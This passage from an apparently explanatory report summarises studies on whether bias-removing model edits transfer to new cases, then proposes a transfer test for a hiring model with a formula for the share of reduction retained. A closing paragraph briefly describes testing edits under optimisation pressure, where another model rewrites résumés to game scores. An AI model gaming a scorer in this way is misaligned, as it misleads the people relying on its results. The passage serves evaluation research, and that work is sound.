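| Karlekar and colleagues, harmful requests (probe) | New dataset | Mostly |
| Karvonen and Marks, race | Names to colleges | Yes, with small reversed gaps |
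| Karlekar and colleagues, toxicity (probe) | New demographic groups | Mostly better than other methods |
| Gupta and colleagues, misleading cues | One cue to another | Partly |
| Glass and colleagues, answer length | Same model after more training | Yes after reinforcement learning, not always after supervised training |
| Lamparth and colleagues, length penalty | Scoring answers to training a model | Answers got shorter, but trivia accuracy fell |

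The rows are hard to compare because the experiments use different models and measures. Few experiments include an edit refitted to the new case, so when an effect weakens, it's often unclear whether the edit failed to transfer or the new case was harder.

### A convincing transfer test

A test for a hiring model could avoid these problems with the following design:

1. Find new cases of each kind in which the unedited model is biased. Without a bias to remove, an edit cannot fail.
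2. Fit the edit on several prompt formats and tasks, using data in which race is unrelated to college, résumé length and qualifications. Choose its strength and neutral value, then freeze it.
3. Change one thing at a time, such as the format, then the task, then the signal of race. Include data that reverse any correlation left over from fitting.
4. In each new case, compare the unedited model with the frozen edit, a random edit of the same size, and an edit refitted to that case.
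5. Count how often the decision changes within new counterfactual pairs, and repeat the earlier checks for damage to the model.

The share of the achievable reduction that carried over is

(u − f)/(u − r),

where u, f and r are the rates of changed decisions with no edit, the frozen edit and the refitted edit. If these rates are 20%, 8% and 4%, the share is 75%. If a random edit gives 18%, its share is 12.5%, so most of the frozen edit's effect comes from its direction. The share means little if the refitted edit barely helps, or if either edit makes the model accept or reject nearly everyone.

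The refitted edit also helps explain why the frozen edit fails. If the refitted edit works, the frozen one probably targeted a confounder, or the model represents race differently in the new case. Fitting one edit to both cases together, with the confounders balanced, can help distinguish these explanations. If the refitted edit fails too, race may be influencing the decision through proxies or other components that this kind of edit doesn't cover.

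The researchers should separately test whether the edit still works under optimisation pressure. Another model could rewrite résumés over many rounds to raise their scores without changing the facts, and the researchers would then repeat the counterfactual comparison on the rewritten versions. For a reward model, they would follow Lamparth and colleagues' recommendation and test the edit with at least two starting models. They should report the worst case as well as the average.
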